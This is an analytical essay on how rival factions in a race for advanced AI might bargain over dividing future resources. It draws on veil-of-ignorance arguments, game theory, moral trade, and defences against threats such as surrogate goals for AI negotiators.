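In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), Nebel also objects that when outcomes are uncertain, Buchak's approach can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences. Something like this could happen to mildly convex factions. If value grows as resources to the power of 1.5, half the resources are worth 0.35 of the whole. Two factions that maximised expected utility would both prefer a fair lottery, worth 0.5, but the cautious chooser would make them split, because squaring the 50% chance of winning reduces the lottery's value to 0.25. (Buchak's paper considers only arrangements that give each person a known outcome, so applying its approach to a lottery extends it.) In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), Weithman rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal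 chance of being anyone, which Buchak adopts from Harsanyi without arguing for it. Without that assumption, the cautious chooser would have no 50% probability to square.

### Putting rival values on one scale

All these sums count total victory as 1 and total defeat as 0 for both factions. *Gains from trade*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried to find a single correct way to merge competing moral theories. Every way of weighting the theories had problems. The one with the most good properties, which the essay calls "a very silly one", gave each theory 1 for its best attainable outcome and 0 for its worst.

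This problem doesn't change Harsanyi's choice between the lottery and the even split as long as both factions' values have the same shape. Counting one faction's utility double doubles the value of both options for that faction, but doesn't change how either faction ranks them.

If the factions' values have different shapes, the choice can depend on how those values are scaled against each other. Suppose one faction has square-root values and the other has quadratic values. On average the split is worth 0.48 and the lottery 0.50, so Harsanyi's chooser would narrowly prefer the lottery. If the first faction's victory counted about 21% more than the second's, the two options would tie, and if it counted more than that, the chooser would prefer the split. It is hard to think of a fact about the factions that would settle whether the first faction's victory should count more.

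The scale matters even more when other divisions are possible. If one of two factions counts double, the average is highest when that faction gets 80% of the resources with square-root values, or all of them with linear values. A commenter on *Gains from trade* noticed the same pattern in the essay's proposal for merging utilities. When Alice and Carol both had linear values, whoever owned slightly more to begin with got everything.

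Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people were possible because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. To judge whether a fish-heavy diet is fair to a group of students, you consider how much they like fish and ignore your own tastes. If you had their biology and life history, you would have their preferences. Rawls objected that someone who imagines becoming each person in turn, with that person's aims, has no aims of their own by which to compare the results. He likened comparing whole ways of life to comparing styles of art. Harsanyi's method seems reasonable for diets and jobs, but it is much less clear how to use it to compare a galaxy of wilderness, as a deep ecologist sees it, with a galaxy of bliss.

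Rawls compared people's shares of goods that anyone would want, such as liberty, opportunity and income. Factions could likewise compare their shares of resources instead of their utilities. This is much simpler, but it treats half the resources as equally good for both sides, even if one side gets 71% of what it wants from half and the other gets 25%.

### Heads, power or plausibility

Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each person, not of being in each faction. Suppose 90% of people belong to one faction and 10% to another, and everyone cares how much of the future follows their values, not how much they personally own. If value is linear in resources, giving the majority everything has an average value of 0.9, compared with 0.82 for dividing resources in proportion to numbers and 0.5 for an even split. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore give the majority everything, which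 is the gamble that Rawls said nobody would take with their religion. If value instead grows with the square root of resources, the highest average comes from giving the minority about 1.2%. Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gives the minority nothing if value is linear and the majority is larger than 71%. Maximin would split the resources evenly, however small the minority was.

Counting factions instead of people would protect small groups, but a faction could then double its claim by splitting in two. Counting this way can also give absurd results. *Gains from trade* imagines a slug that may own a single leaf negotiating with a republic that spans the galaxy. If their preferences counted equally, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production would go to the slug. The essay points out that the republic, which already combines the preferences of countless individuals, would never agree to this.

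Its solution is to scale each side's utility by how much that side would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The slug would gain a galaxy and the republic would gain a leaf, so the scaling shrinks the slug's preferences enormously and the republic gets nearly everything. A powerful faction might well accept such terms. But they depend on who is powerful, which is exactly what the veil was supposed to hide. (Whether a faction that knows it is strong has any reason to honour a choice made in ignorance is a separate question.)

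A third possibility is to weight each set of values by how likely it is to be correct. A set with a 90% chance of being correct would then get what the 90% majority got, including total control if values are linear. This suits a chooser who wants the best outcome by the correct values, but the factions would have to agree on the probabilities. They don't agree now, and if they forgot their moral convictions, it is hard to see what they would base an estimate on.

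The deals between the United States and China that Forethought discusses rely on a much thinner veil. Each country knows what it wants and is unsure only about who will win, so it can compare its own prospects with and without a deal. Nobody has to measure rival values on a common scale or decide how to count individuals. But this kind of uncertainty protects only those who might win. A small country with no chance of a decisive strategic advantage is not behind this veil, and neither are animals.

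### Abhorrent values

A faction might want something terrible, such as a future full of suffering. Harsanyi's chooser takes on the preferences of whoever they might become, so unless modified, his rule counts that faction's satisfaction like anyone else's. Rawls argues that nobody behind the veil would propose racist principles, since they might turn out to be one of the victims. This argument works only if the victims are among the people the chooser could become. If the chooser could only be a member of one of the competing factions, the victims' interests might not count at all.

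The result would change if the victims were also behind the veil. Maximin would forbid a future in which some beings lived in torment if a better minimum was available, however much the faction wanted that future. If the parties maximized average utility instead, the result would depend on how many victims there were. But the agreement itself would help determine who exists. Buchak assumes a fixed population, so average and total utility rank societies in the same order. When the population can vary, the two rankings can differ, and the veil doesn't determine which to use.

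Another way to exclude cruel aims is to ignore everyone's preferences about other people. Buchak does this for fairness, because if Alice is happier when Bob is happy, counting all of Alice's happiness gives Bob's interests extra weight. Applied to factions, this would exclude not only the wish to make others suffer, but also the animal welfarists' wish to stop suffering and every faction's wish to see others live as it thinks best. The remaining preferences would mostly be for room to live by one's own values, which a modest share could satisfy. Compromise would then win easily, but only because most of what the factions were competing over would be ignored.

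Rawls also considered sects that would suppress the others if they could. He thought such a sect had no right to complain when others restricted it, but that they should restrict it only if their own security or free institutions were in danger. He expected most intolerant groups to accept liberty eventually under a just constitution. The exception was a sect strong enough to impose its will at once, or growing so fast that its members would not have time to change their minds. He said that philosophy alone could not settle what to do about such a sect. A hostile faction on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage would fit Rawls's exception.

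## Why a faction that knows its own position might still honour that choice

Nobody is actually behind a veil of ignorance, and a faction on the verge of winning knows where it stands. It can admit that Rawls's or Harsanyi's chooser would have agreed to share, and still ask why that should matter to it now. The essayist Scott Alexander illustrates this objection with a king in *Cooperation Un-Veiled*. Someone who didn't know whether they would be king or subject would agree to ban oppression, but the real king knows he is the king and wants to keep oppressing people.

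### A hundred men ranked by strength

Alexander tried to work out how much agreement people could reach without a veil of ignorance. His model has a hundred men, numbered from Mr. 1 to Mr. 100 in order of strength. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can always oppress the weaker at no risk to himself. A god enforces every oath, so nobody needs to worry about broken promises.

Suppose someone proposes a ban on thefts in which the thief gains what the victim loses. Mr. 25 is the stronger man in about 25 of every 100 meetings and the weaker in 75, so without the ban he loses 50 units overall and should accept it. Mr. 99 gains 98 units without the ban and should refuse. But even Mr. 99 would accept a ban on breaking people's ribs to relieve a bad mood, if each beating hurt the victim more than a hundred times as much as it pleased the attacker, because the one beating he suffered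 would outweigh the 99 he gave. In general, Mr. k gains from a universal ban if the oppression harms victims more than k/(100 − k) times as much as it benefits oppressors. That ratio is 1 for Mr. 50 and 9 for Mr. 90, but no ratio is high enough for Mr. 100, because nobody can oppress him.

The graded agreements this suggests, with the strongest men accepting rules only against the most wasteful cruelty, would all fail. Mr. 50 can see that nobody above him will sign the ban on theft, so by signing he would give up his own thefts and still suffer all of theirs. Once he refuses, Mr. 49 is in the same position, and so on down to Mr. 2. The ban on breaking ribs fails too, because Mr. 99 needs protection only from Mr. 100, who won't sign. Conditional oaths don't help, since the strongest man in any group of signatories gives something up and gets no protection in return.

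The model leaves out payments between the men, which could make them better off. If a beating would hurt Mr. 1 by 100 units and benefit Mr. 100 by one, Mr. 1 could pay Mr. 100 ten units to swear never to do it, and both would gain. With a god to enforce the oaths, weaker men could pay to avoid any oppression that hurts them more than it helps the oppressor. But this is protection money, which leaves Mr. 100 with at least as much as he could have taken by force and gives him a reason to threaten people he would otherwise have ignored.

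### Before anyone knows who will win

The men in this model always know who would win a fight. Alexander also suggests a version in which a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the combined strength of both fighters. If strength is proportional to rank, Mr. 100 now loses about 31% of his fights. He would gain from a universal ban on any oppression that harms its victims more than about 2.3 times as much as it benefits oppressors, and so would everyone weaker. If the oath took effect only once all hundred men had sworn it, they would all have reason to swear.

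Factions in a race for advanced AI are behind a real but thinner version of Rawls's veil as long as nobody knows who will win. Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before anyone sends out the first self-replicating probes to settle it. But a small faction that expects to grow may prefer to wait. Tomasik compares such a faction to a start-up deciding whether to sell, such as Groupon, which turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

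Factions also learn more about their chances as the race goes on. Suppose two evenly matched factions, each valuing an outcome at the square root of its share, agree to split everything equally. The split is worth 0.71 to each, compared with an expected 0.5 from competing. A faction that later has more than a 71% chance of winning would do better to break the agreement if it could do so without penalty. A faction that has already won could take everything. Its earlier ignorance was a good reason to sign but is no reason to keep its word now, so only enforcement that the factions set up beforehand could hold it to the deal.

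### Being known to keep agreements

Alexander's model follows up *The Invisible Nation* (2014), which tries to derive morality from economics and game theory and opens with the suspicion that the philosopher David Gauthier had already done it much better. Gauthier wanted to show that moral constraints are rational even for people who care only about their own ends. His bargainers know who they are and what advantages they have.

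Gauthier distinguishes a *straightforward maximiser*, which does whatever best serves its ends at each moment, from a *constrained maximiser*, which keeps to terms that rational bargainers would accept, as long as others do the same. A constrained maximiser sometimes loses by keeping to these terms, but people who can recognise it will make deals with it that they would refuse to a straightforward one. Gauthier holds that these deals are valuable enough to make the constraint worthwhile.

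Whether that is true for our two factions depends on how well they can spot a cheat. Suppose one of them secretly plans to break the deal if it comes out ahead. If its rival notices, there is no deal, and the cheat is left with the contest, which is worth 0.5. If the rival doesn't notice, the cheat gets everything half the time and its agreed share the other half, averaging 0.85. An honest faction gets 0.71, so honesty is better if the rival has more than a 41% chance of noticing. If values are linear, honesty is never better, because the deal is worth no more than the contest, so a cheat loses nothing when its rival refuses to sign. But if fighting would destroy 10% of the value, a linear faction should be honest when the chance of detection is above 83%.

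Lies might become much easier to detect. Forethought lists extremely accurate lie detection among the technologies that deserve research because they could have lasting effects, and it expects advanced AI to enable or speed up most of these technologies. For now, a faction that gathers power to do good looks much like one that gathers it for selfish reasons, which is partly why Forethought expects openly cooperative projects to attract more support.

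In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik advises helping groups whose values differ from yours when you would give up little by doing so, unless they prove uncooperative. This applies even if you don't care about their values at all. One reason is that most dealings are repeated. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the successful strategies never cheated first, but did retaliate. Tomasik grants that the final race for artificial general intelligence is a one-off game, but points out that the rivals will face many smaller choices along the way and can reward or punish each other for those.

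Repetition stops helping if the players know when the game will end. As Alexander explains, if both know that there will be exactly 100 rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, because nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people often avoid this problem because they don't know which round will be the last, but a faction with a decisive strategic advantage does know.

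Once a faction has won, it no longer needs a good reputation, so one that had only pretended to be a constrained maximiser would break its agreement, though a sincere one would keep it. Gauthier's theory also doesn't protect anyone whose cooperation the winner never needed, such as a weak country or wild animals. It does limit threats, because bargainers may not start from gains they could make only by leaving others worse off than if the two sides had never met. Mr. 100 therefore couldn't charge people for leaving their ribs alone. But if he cared only about his own ends, he would have no clear reason to accept that limit.

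### Keeping to a policy chosen earlier

MacAskill's advice to act as if behind the veil rests on what Forethought calls decision-theoretic arguments, for which Forethought cites the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), Christiano argued that trying to change society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it worked. Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, summarises the worry as a zero-sum game in which each group's campaign prompts others to promote opposing values and nothing changes overall. A group choosing one policy for everyone, itself included, would want every group to abstain from campaigning. But Baumann replies that values are almost never exact opposites, and that even in a real prisoner's dilemma it can be rational to defect.

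The general idea is to follow the policy that would have looked best before you learned your situation, even if another action would now serve you better. A standard example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who is very good at reading people finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay on arrival. Once you are there, paying gains you nothing, but someone who wouldn't pay would still be in the desert. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that declining to grab power may sometimes be like paying the driver. It can look like a mistake at the time, but others can trust and work with people who act this way.

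A victorious faction has less reason to share than the hitchhiker has to pay, because the driver predicted what the hitchhiker would do, while the losing faction may have had no idea what the winner would do. Sharing was a good policy only if the rival would also have shared if it had won. Take two evenly matched factions with square-root values, and suppose that neither would share with a rival that wouldn't do the same. A policy of keeping everything is worth 0.5. Sharing is worth 0.71 if the rival would have shared too, but only 0.35 if it would have kept everything. Sharing is therefore better only if there was more than a 41% chance that the rival would have shared, the same figure as for spotting a cheat. With linear values, sharing can at best tie. A 41% chance seems plausible if the two factions reason about such choices in much the same way, and much less plausible if the rival has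 never heard of the argument.

It is also unclear how far back the faction should imagine itself choosing. If it imagines a time when it knew its values but not its chances, it has a reason to share with rivals that might have won, but not with others. If it imagines a time before it had any values, its choice is closer to Harsanyi's, in which it could have been anyone. But no faction was ever in that position, and one that now wants only its own values to succeed can reasonably ask why it should care what it would have chosen there.

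Unlike the argument from reputation, this one still applies after victory, but it will persuade only a winner that accepts this way of making decisions. A winner that judges each action only by its future consequences would keep everything. Forethought groups this argument with others about cooperating with beings who may be simulating us. If a faction thought its victory might be a simulation, run by someone more powerful to see how it treated the losers, it would have a selfish reason to treat them well. But few factions are likely to give up half of everything for that reason.

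### Fairness as something a faction already wants

None of these answers depends on a faction caring about its rivals, but many people do care about treating others fairly. Carlsmith calls this being "nice", which means giving some weight to what other people want for its own sake and respecting the boundaries around what is theirs. He thinks that if you woke up in a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers and had the power to take it over, you should probably leave them mostly alone, even if you think paperclips are worthless.

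A nice faction would still have this reason after it had won. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a team of programmers who could make an AI carry out their own idealised wishes for the whole future. He thought they should include the rest of humanity's wishes as well, partly out of fairness. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly advises researchers in that position to hand the decision to a good process instead of choosing the outcome themselves. Carlsmith would also include at least some AI systems with values unlike ours, if they have moral status and already share the world with us.

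One objection to this advice is that if the programmers' idealised wishes include fairness, an AI that followed only those wishes would be fair anyway. If they don't include it, sharing would be a mistake by the programmers' own standards. Carlsmith answers that some choices can't be undone. If you take over the world to find out whether you should have, you may learn too late that you shouldn't have.

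Niceness may not guarantee the losers much, though. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips and gradually become more powerful than everyone else combined. They leave everyone else plenty of room by today's standards, but turn most of the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks that would be a catastrophic waste, but sees it as more like winning a race to settle empty land than like invading a country, and it isn't clear that liberal norms forbid it.

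Carlsmith cites an estimate that about twenty billion galaxies are within reach. If the winners kept all but one of them, losers who wanted only a single galaxy would be fully satisfied. Losers with square-root values would get about 0.0007% of the value they would get from having every galaxy, compared with 71% from an even split. So winners could respect everyone's boundaries and still be very far from honouring the choice made behind the veil. To honour it, they would also have to think that unclaimed galaxies should be shared.

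The paperclip example may make a rival's victory look worse than a real one would be, since a rival that filled the galaxies with music would be much easier to tolerate. But some aims are too terrible to tolerate, and Carlsmith does not think niceness requires letting people torture or enslave others on their own property. Respecting boundaries also doesn't ensure that the future contains any love or joy. People who care about those things need enough power to keep them in existence, so even a nice faction has some reason to compete.

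A faction moved by both niceness and the policy argument should avoid counting the same intuition twice. If it already gives weight to its rivals' wishes and also acts as though it might have been one of them, it could give away more than either argument supports.

A faction that plans to be generous after winning might also change its mind. Forethought warns that people who gain power may come to care less about the ideals they wanted it for, or may have been wrong about their motives from the start. A faction that sincerely intends to share should therefore want an agreement it can't easily break, and should make it before it wins.

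## How much a deal is worth, and how to divide it

A faction that wants a binding agreement before the race is over needs to know what such an agreement is worth to it. Its *certainty equivalent* is the guaranteed amount it would value exactly as much as taking its chances in the contest, so it should accept any deal that guarantees it more. The *surplus* is the total to be divided minus both sides' certainty equivalents. Both sides will prefer the deal to the contest under any division that gives each of them some of the surplus.

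### A race for 10,000 units

In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Forethought calculates the surplus for a race between the United States and China. The winner gains a decisive strategic advantage and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the loser keeps only 1. Each country values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is equally good, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, victory is worth 4 and defeat 0.

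At even odds the race has an expected value of 2, which is also the value of 100 units for certain. Each country should therefore accept any guarantee above 100 units, or 1% of the total. The two certainty equivalents add up to 200 units and leave a surplus of 9,800. If *p* is the chance that the United States wins, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)), so:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

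The surplus falls to 6,016 units when one country has a 90% chance of winning, and to 879 when it has a 99% chance. At 99%, the likely winner would insist on at least 91% of everything, and the other country would settle for about 0.01%. An even split is acceptable to both countries as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

The deal creates no new resources. About 10,000 units are available either way, and the surplus is what remains after each side gets the minimum it would accept to give up the race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests, without giving numbers, that states' incentives to sign an AI agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the runner-up. In Forethought's example, the surplus is most sensitive to this gap when the leader is already very likely to win. It shrinks by 39% as the leader's chance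 of winning rises from 50% to 90%, then loses 85% of what remains as that chance rises to 99%.

### What the logarithm contributes

Forethought uses logarithms throughout this example, but it is easy to repeat the calculation with other values.

| How each country values resources | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90% | Surplus at 99% | An even split suits both up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 | 92% |
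| Square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 | 70% |
| Linear | none | none | none | 50% |
| Square | none | none | none | never |

Square-root values are also concave, but they halve the surplus at even odds and make an even split unacceptable to a country with a 75% chance of winning. Linear values leave no surplus. With quadratic values, each country would demand 7,071 units at even odds, for a total of 14,142, which is more than there are to divide.

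The size of the surplus also depends on what the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the surplus at even odds would be 8,000. If it kept nothing, a country with logarithmic values would regard defeat as infinitely bad and would accept any share above zero, however small, to avoid even the slightest risk of it. Few governments behave like that, so the logarithm probably exaggerates how much they would give up for safety when total ruin is possible. The logarithm is a more natural choice for people who mainly want to be comfortably rich.

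Only one side needs concave values for a deal to create a surplus. Tomasik compares this with insurance, where both sides gain from the policy because the owner cares a lot about the risk of the house burning down and the company barely does. If one country in the race had linear values and the other logarithmic ones, the surplus at even odds would still be about 4,900 units. The linear country would need half of everything to accept a deal, and the other would need 1%.

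The same reasoning supports deals made before anyone knows how much there will be to share. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear values and Bob has logarithmic ones. Each will own 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, and the two are equally likely. Bob promises Annie 30 of his units in the rich future, and Annie promises him 8 of hers in the poor one. Her expected holding rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's falls from 55 to 44, but he would have 18 units instead of 10 in the poor future, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. A faction that wants as many galaxies as possible could likewise increase its expected holdings by insuring people who would be content with much less.

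### The price of waiting

Forethought argues that the two countries should sign as early as they can, because waiting lowers the surplus they can expect from a deal. If both reason well from the same information, today's estimate of *p* is the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, since otherwise they would have changed it today. Because the surplus curve bends downwards, a move towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it.

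If the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race, the surplus is 8,409 units. News will soon either raise that chance to 90% or lower it to 70%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be 6,016 units at 90% or 9,353 at 70%, an average of 7,685. Both countries can therefore expect it to shrink by 724 units, even though the race might become closer.

Waiting can still benefit one of the countries. Suppose they always give each side its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. Signing today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. Signing after the news gives the United States 6,148 on average and China 3,852. The United States, as the leader, therefore has a reason to wait, because on average the news strengthens its fallback more than China's.

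Forethought answers, correctly, that China can offer the leader better terms for signing now and that both would then gain, but the gain is small. Allowing for its dislike of risk, the United States would want 6,091 units today to give up the later deal, and China would want 3,759. Together they need 9,850 of the 10,000 units, so signing early gains them only about 150 in total. Most of the 724 units that disappear from the surplus go to the leader as bargaining power.

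The larger danger is that one side wins before the sides reach a deal and then has no reason to share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the same applies within a country. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government, but people who come close to such power will resist restrictions they would have accepted earlier.

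### Dividing the gains

The parties still have to agree on how to divide a surplus of several thousand units. Economists call this the bargaining problem, and they start from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party can expect if there is no deal. Suppose that in Tomasik's dispute over wild animals, the deep ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the animal welfarists have 20%. If total victory is worth 100 to each side, the disagreement point is 80 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists, and neither will accept less.

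Tomasik's trade-off curve gives the ecologists 100 − W²/100 when the welfarists get W. Both sides gain from every point on the curve between 96 for the ecologists and 20 for the welfarists at one end, and 80 and 44.7 at the other. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the point that maximises the product of the two gains:

(W − 20) × (100 − W²/100 − 80)

The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the rule avoids the deals at either extreme. In Tomasik's table of round numbers, the best point is near 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists, and the exact solution is 88.9 and 33.3. Doubling one side's scale doubles every product, so the same deal still has the largest one. This is an advantage when moral views compete, because nobody has to decide how much a victory for ecology counts against a victory for animal welfare, which was a serious difficulty for Harsanyi's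 average.

The best-known rival to Nash's rule, from the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Here the largest possible gains are 16 for the ecologists and 24.7 for the welfarists, and each side gets 55% of its own. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) also describes an egalitarian rule, which gives both sides equal gains in points, and a Rawlsian one, which makes the worse-off side's total as high as possible.

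| Rule | Ecologists | Welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 80 | 20 |
| Equal gains | 90.6 | 30.6 |
| Nash | 88.9 | 33.3 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 88.8 | 33.5 |
| Rawlsian, if the ecologists must agree | 80 | 44.7 |
| Rawlsian, ignoring power | 61.8 | 61.8 |

The first three rules give the welfarists between 30 and 34. The balance of power matters much more than which of them is used, since Nash's rule would give the welfarists about 61 if the two sides were evenly matched.

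The choice of rule matters more when one side is desperate. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning Forethought's race, it would be better off with half the resources than with no deal. Dividing the surplus equally in units would give it 70%, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule about 85%, and Nash's about 88%. China would be close to ruin without a deal, so on a logarithmic scale it gains enormously from its first few hundred units and little from the rest. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) observes that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to a bargaining advantage than Kalai and Smorodinsky's does, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the latter.

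### Which split is fair?

*On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) says that each bargaining solution corresponds to a different notion of fairness. Nash's rule, for example, treats the two sides alike once their disagreement points are set, regardless of where those points came from. A faction with an 80% chance of winning because most people support it gets the same deal as one that owes its 80% to stolen technology.

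The last row of the table shows why Tomasik expects power to prevail over the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say. An ecologist who can expect 80 from the contest has no self-interested reason to accept 61.8.

An equal split between two factions with equally good claims seems fair, because they would choose it behind the veil if their values were concave. A split that matches their power is better described as a way to avoid a fight. But if one faction is four times as strong because it has four times as many members, giving it more than half may be fair as well as realistic.

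For someone who cares about the correct values, an unfair deal can still be much better than none. If value grows with the square root of resources and each side is equally likely to be right, an even split is worth 0.71, an 80–20 split is worth 0.67 and the contest is worth 0.5. Most of the benefit comes from having a deal at all, so a weaker faction that insists on an even split could lose that benefit.

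### Making generous offers pay

Whoever applies a bargaining rule has to know what each side wants. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a procedure that two parties can follow even if nobody else knows their preferences. Their example is Julius Caesar and Marcus Bibulus, who shared Rome's highest office in 59 BC and disagreed bitterly about policy.

Policies can be represented as points on a line from 0 to 1, with Caesar wanting 0 and Bibulus wanting 1. Caesar first offers a menu of policies. Bibulus can pick one of them, or reject the menu and offer his own, from which Caesar must choose. The only restriction is that Bibulus's menu has to be at least as large as Caesar's.

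If Caesar offers only the policies from 0 to 0.3, Bibulus can reply with those from 0.7 to 1, and the best Caesar can then do is 0.7. If Caesar offers everything from 0 to 0.5, Bibulus can't do better than 0.5, whether he picks from that range or replies with another. So Caesar should offer half the line, and they end up in the middle. Echenique and Núñez score each policy, for each party, by the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no better than that one. They define the compromise as the policy whose lower score is highest, and prove that under fairly general conditions two parties who both think ahead will always reach it.

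If two factions used the procedure to divide resources, and each simply wanted as much as possible, they would split them equally, regardless of their strength or the shape of their values. That outcome is fair by the veil-of-ignorance standard, but a faction with a 95% chance of winning would probably refuse to take part. Echenique and Núñez don't allow the parties to walk away, but they suggest adding that option in future work. The procedure also works only for two parties.

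A less obvious weakness is that somebody must decide how to measure the size of a menu. Echenique and Núñez prove that almost any efficient outcome that gives neither party its favourite counts as the compromise on some measure. There is a natural measure for shares of land or energy but not for a menu of possible civilisations, so the factions could end up fighting over the measure instead of the policy.

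### Trading on moral differences

So far the two sides have mostly divided one pile of resources, but they can do better if they want different things from it. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Typically, each side thinks the exchange improves the world by its own moral view.

Ord's first example is a deal between Victoria, a vegetarian who cares about farm animals, and Paul, who cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Giving up meat is a small sacrifice for Paul, and he values the several hundred dollars a year it brings to poor people. Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

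People who disagree completely about an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, since both think it a good charity and their donations would have cancelled out. This can work even if both are overconfident and each believes their own campaign is twice as effective per dollar as the other. Each would then expect the other's $1,000 to cancel only $500 of their own, leaving the equivalent of $500 for their side. They should therefore agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam as long as each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

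Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies the idea to the whole accessible universe. Most people might want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, which would fit inside the Milky Way. A smaller group might be total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and don't mind where it is. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. The utilitarians might manage this even with little power, much as a collector with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving coins that carry Caesar's portrait because their owners would rather have the money.

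The deal depends on one side being easy to satisfy, and it helps much less when two sides with linear views want the same galaxies for different purposes. Timing may also matter. Forethought notes that people who are not yet rich might trade away distant resources for things they want soon, but would be much less willing to do so once they had those things. A majority that decided by vote might not trade at all, and could ban things that it doesn't value highly but a minority does.

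Factions can even bet on the answers to moral questions. Ava, from Forethought's example, gives a 10% chance to a view on which resources do 100 times as much good. She could bet with Ben, who values resources equally in every case. Each has 50 units. Ben promises Ava all of his if the view proves correct, and Ava promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. If an AI that both trusted could judge the question reliably, bets like this would move resources towards people who wanted to act on the correct values.

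When no division suits both sides, Ord suggests a lottery. Two people who would achieve more by working together on either one's project, but who can't agree on which, can toss a coin. Factions with quadratic values are in a similar position. If each has an even chance of winning the contest, no split of the 10,000 units would satisfy both, but drawing lots would give them the same gamble without the destruction.

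Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul is avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Contracts and inspections help with the first problem but not the second. Ord also accepts that a trade can make the world worse by the correct values even when both sides approve of it. He considers this unlikely, because our moral views probably cluster near the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the truth to look alien to us, which would make approval by both sides weaker evidence that a trade is good.

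### Threats

A further problem Ord mentions is that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, which is close to extortion.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice announces that if Bob doesn't leave the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. She has no other use for the advertisements, so the threat works only if Bob believes she is committed to running them. If he gives in, she gets the market without spending anything, but if he refuses, she wastes $100 and damages his business. Suppose the market is worth $1,000 to Alice. On average, she then gains from the threat if there is more than a 9% chance that Bob will give in.

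Driving a hard bargain differs from what Alice does to Bob, which leaves him worse off than if he had never met her. Tomasik's staple-makers could leave room for paperclips inside their staples, and might demand more than their share of resources in return. If the paperclip-makers refuse, they only go without that favour.

Bargaining rules that start from the disagreement point reward threats. In the dispute over wild animals, suppose the ecologists commit to a spiteful act if talks fail, which would lower their own score by 2 points and the welfarists' by 20. The disagreement point moves from 80 and 20 to 78 and 0. Nash's rule now gives the ecologists 92.7 instead of 88.9 and the welfarists 27.1 instead of 33.3, even though the ecologists never carry out the threat and would regret doing so.

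Sometimes threats fail and the party that made them carries them out. Forethought warns that even a small risk of this could cancel the benefits of trade, since some terrible things may take few resources to produce. Suppose a hybrid good raises the value of a shared future from 0.5 to 0.9, but carrying out threats uses up 1% of all resources. If those resources do 40 times as much harm as they could have done good, the harm cancels the entire gain. A future with many factions has more parties who could make threats than a future with one ruler, so the risk of threats being carried out is an argument against dividing power.

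People with the correct values could also lose most of their resources to extortion, even if no one carries out a threat. Forethought suggests that they may be less willing than others to use extortion, and so would give in to it more often than they gained from it. It recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, but doubts whether every faction would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. There is little public research on threats, partly because discussing them can make them more likely.

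Oesterheld and colleagues tested one partial remedy, a *surrogate goal*. Bob tells his AI negotiator to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the negotiator refuses her demand and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

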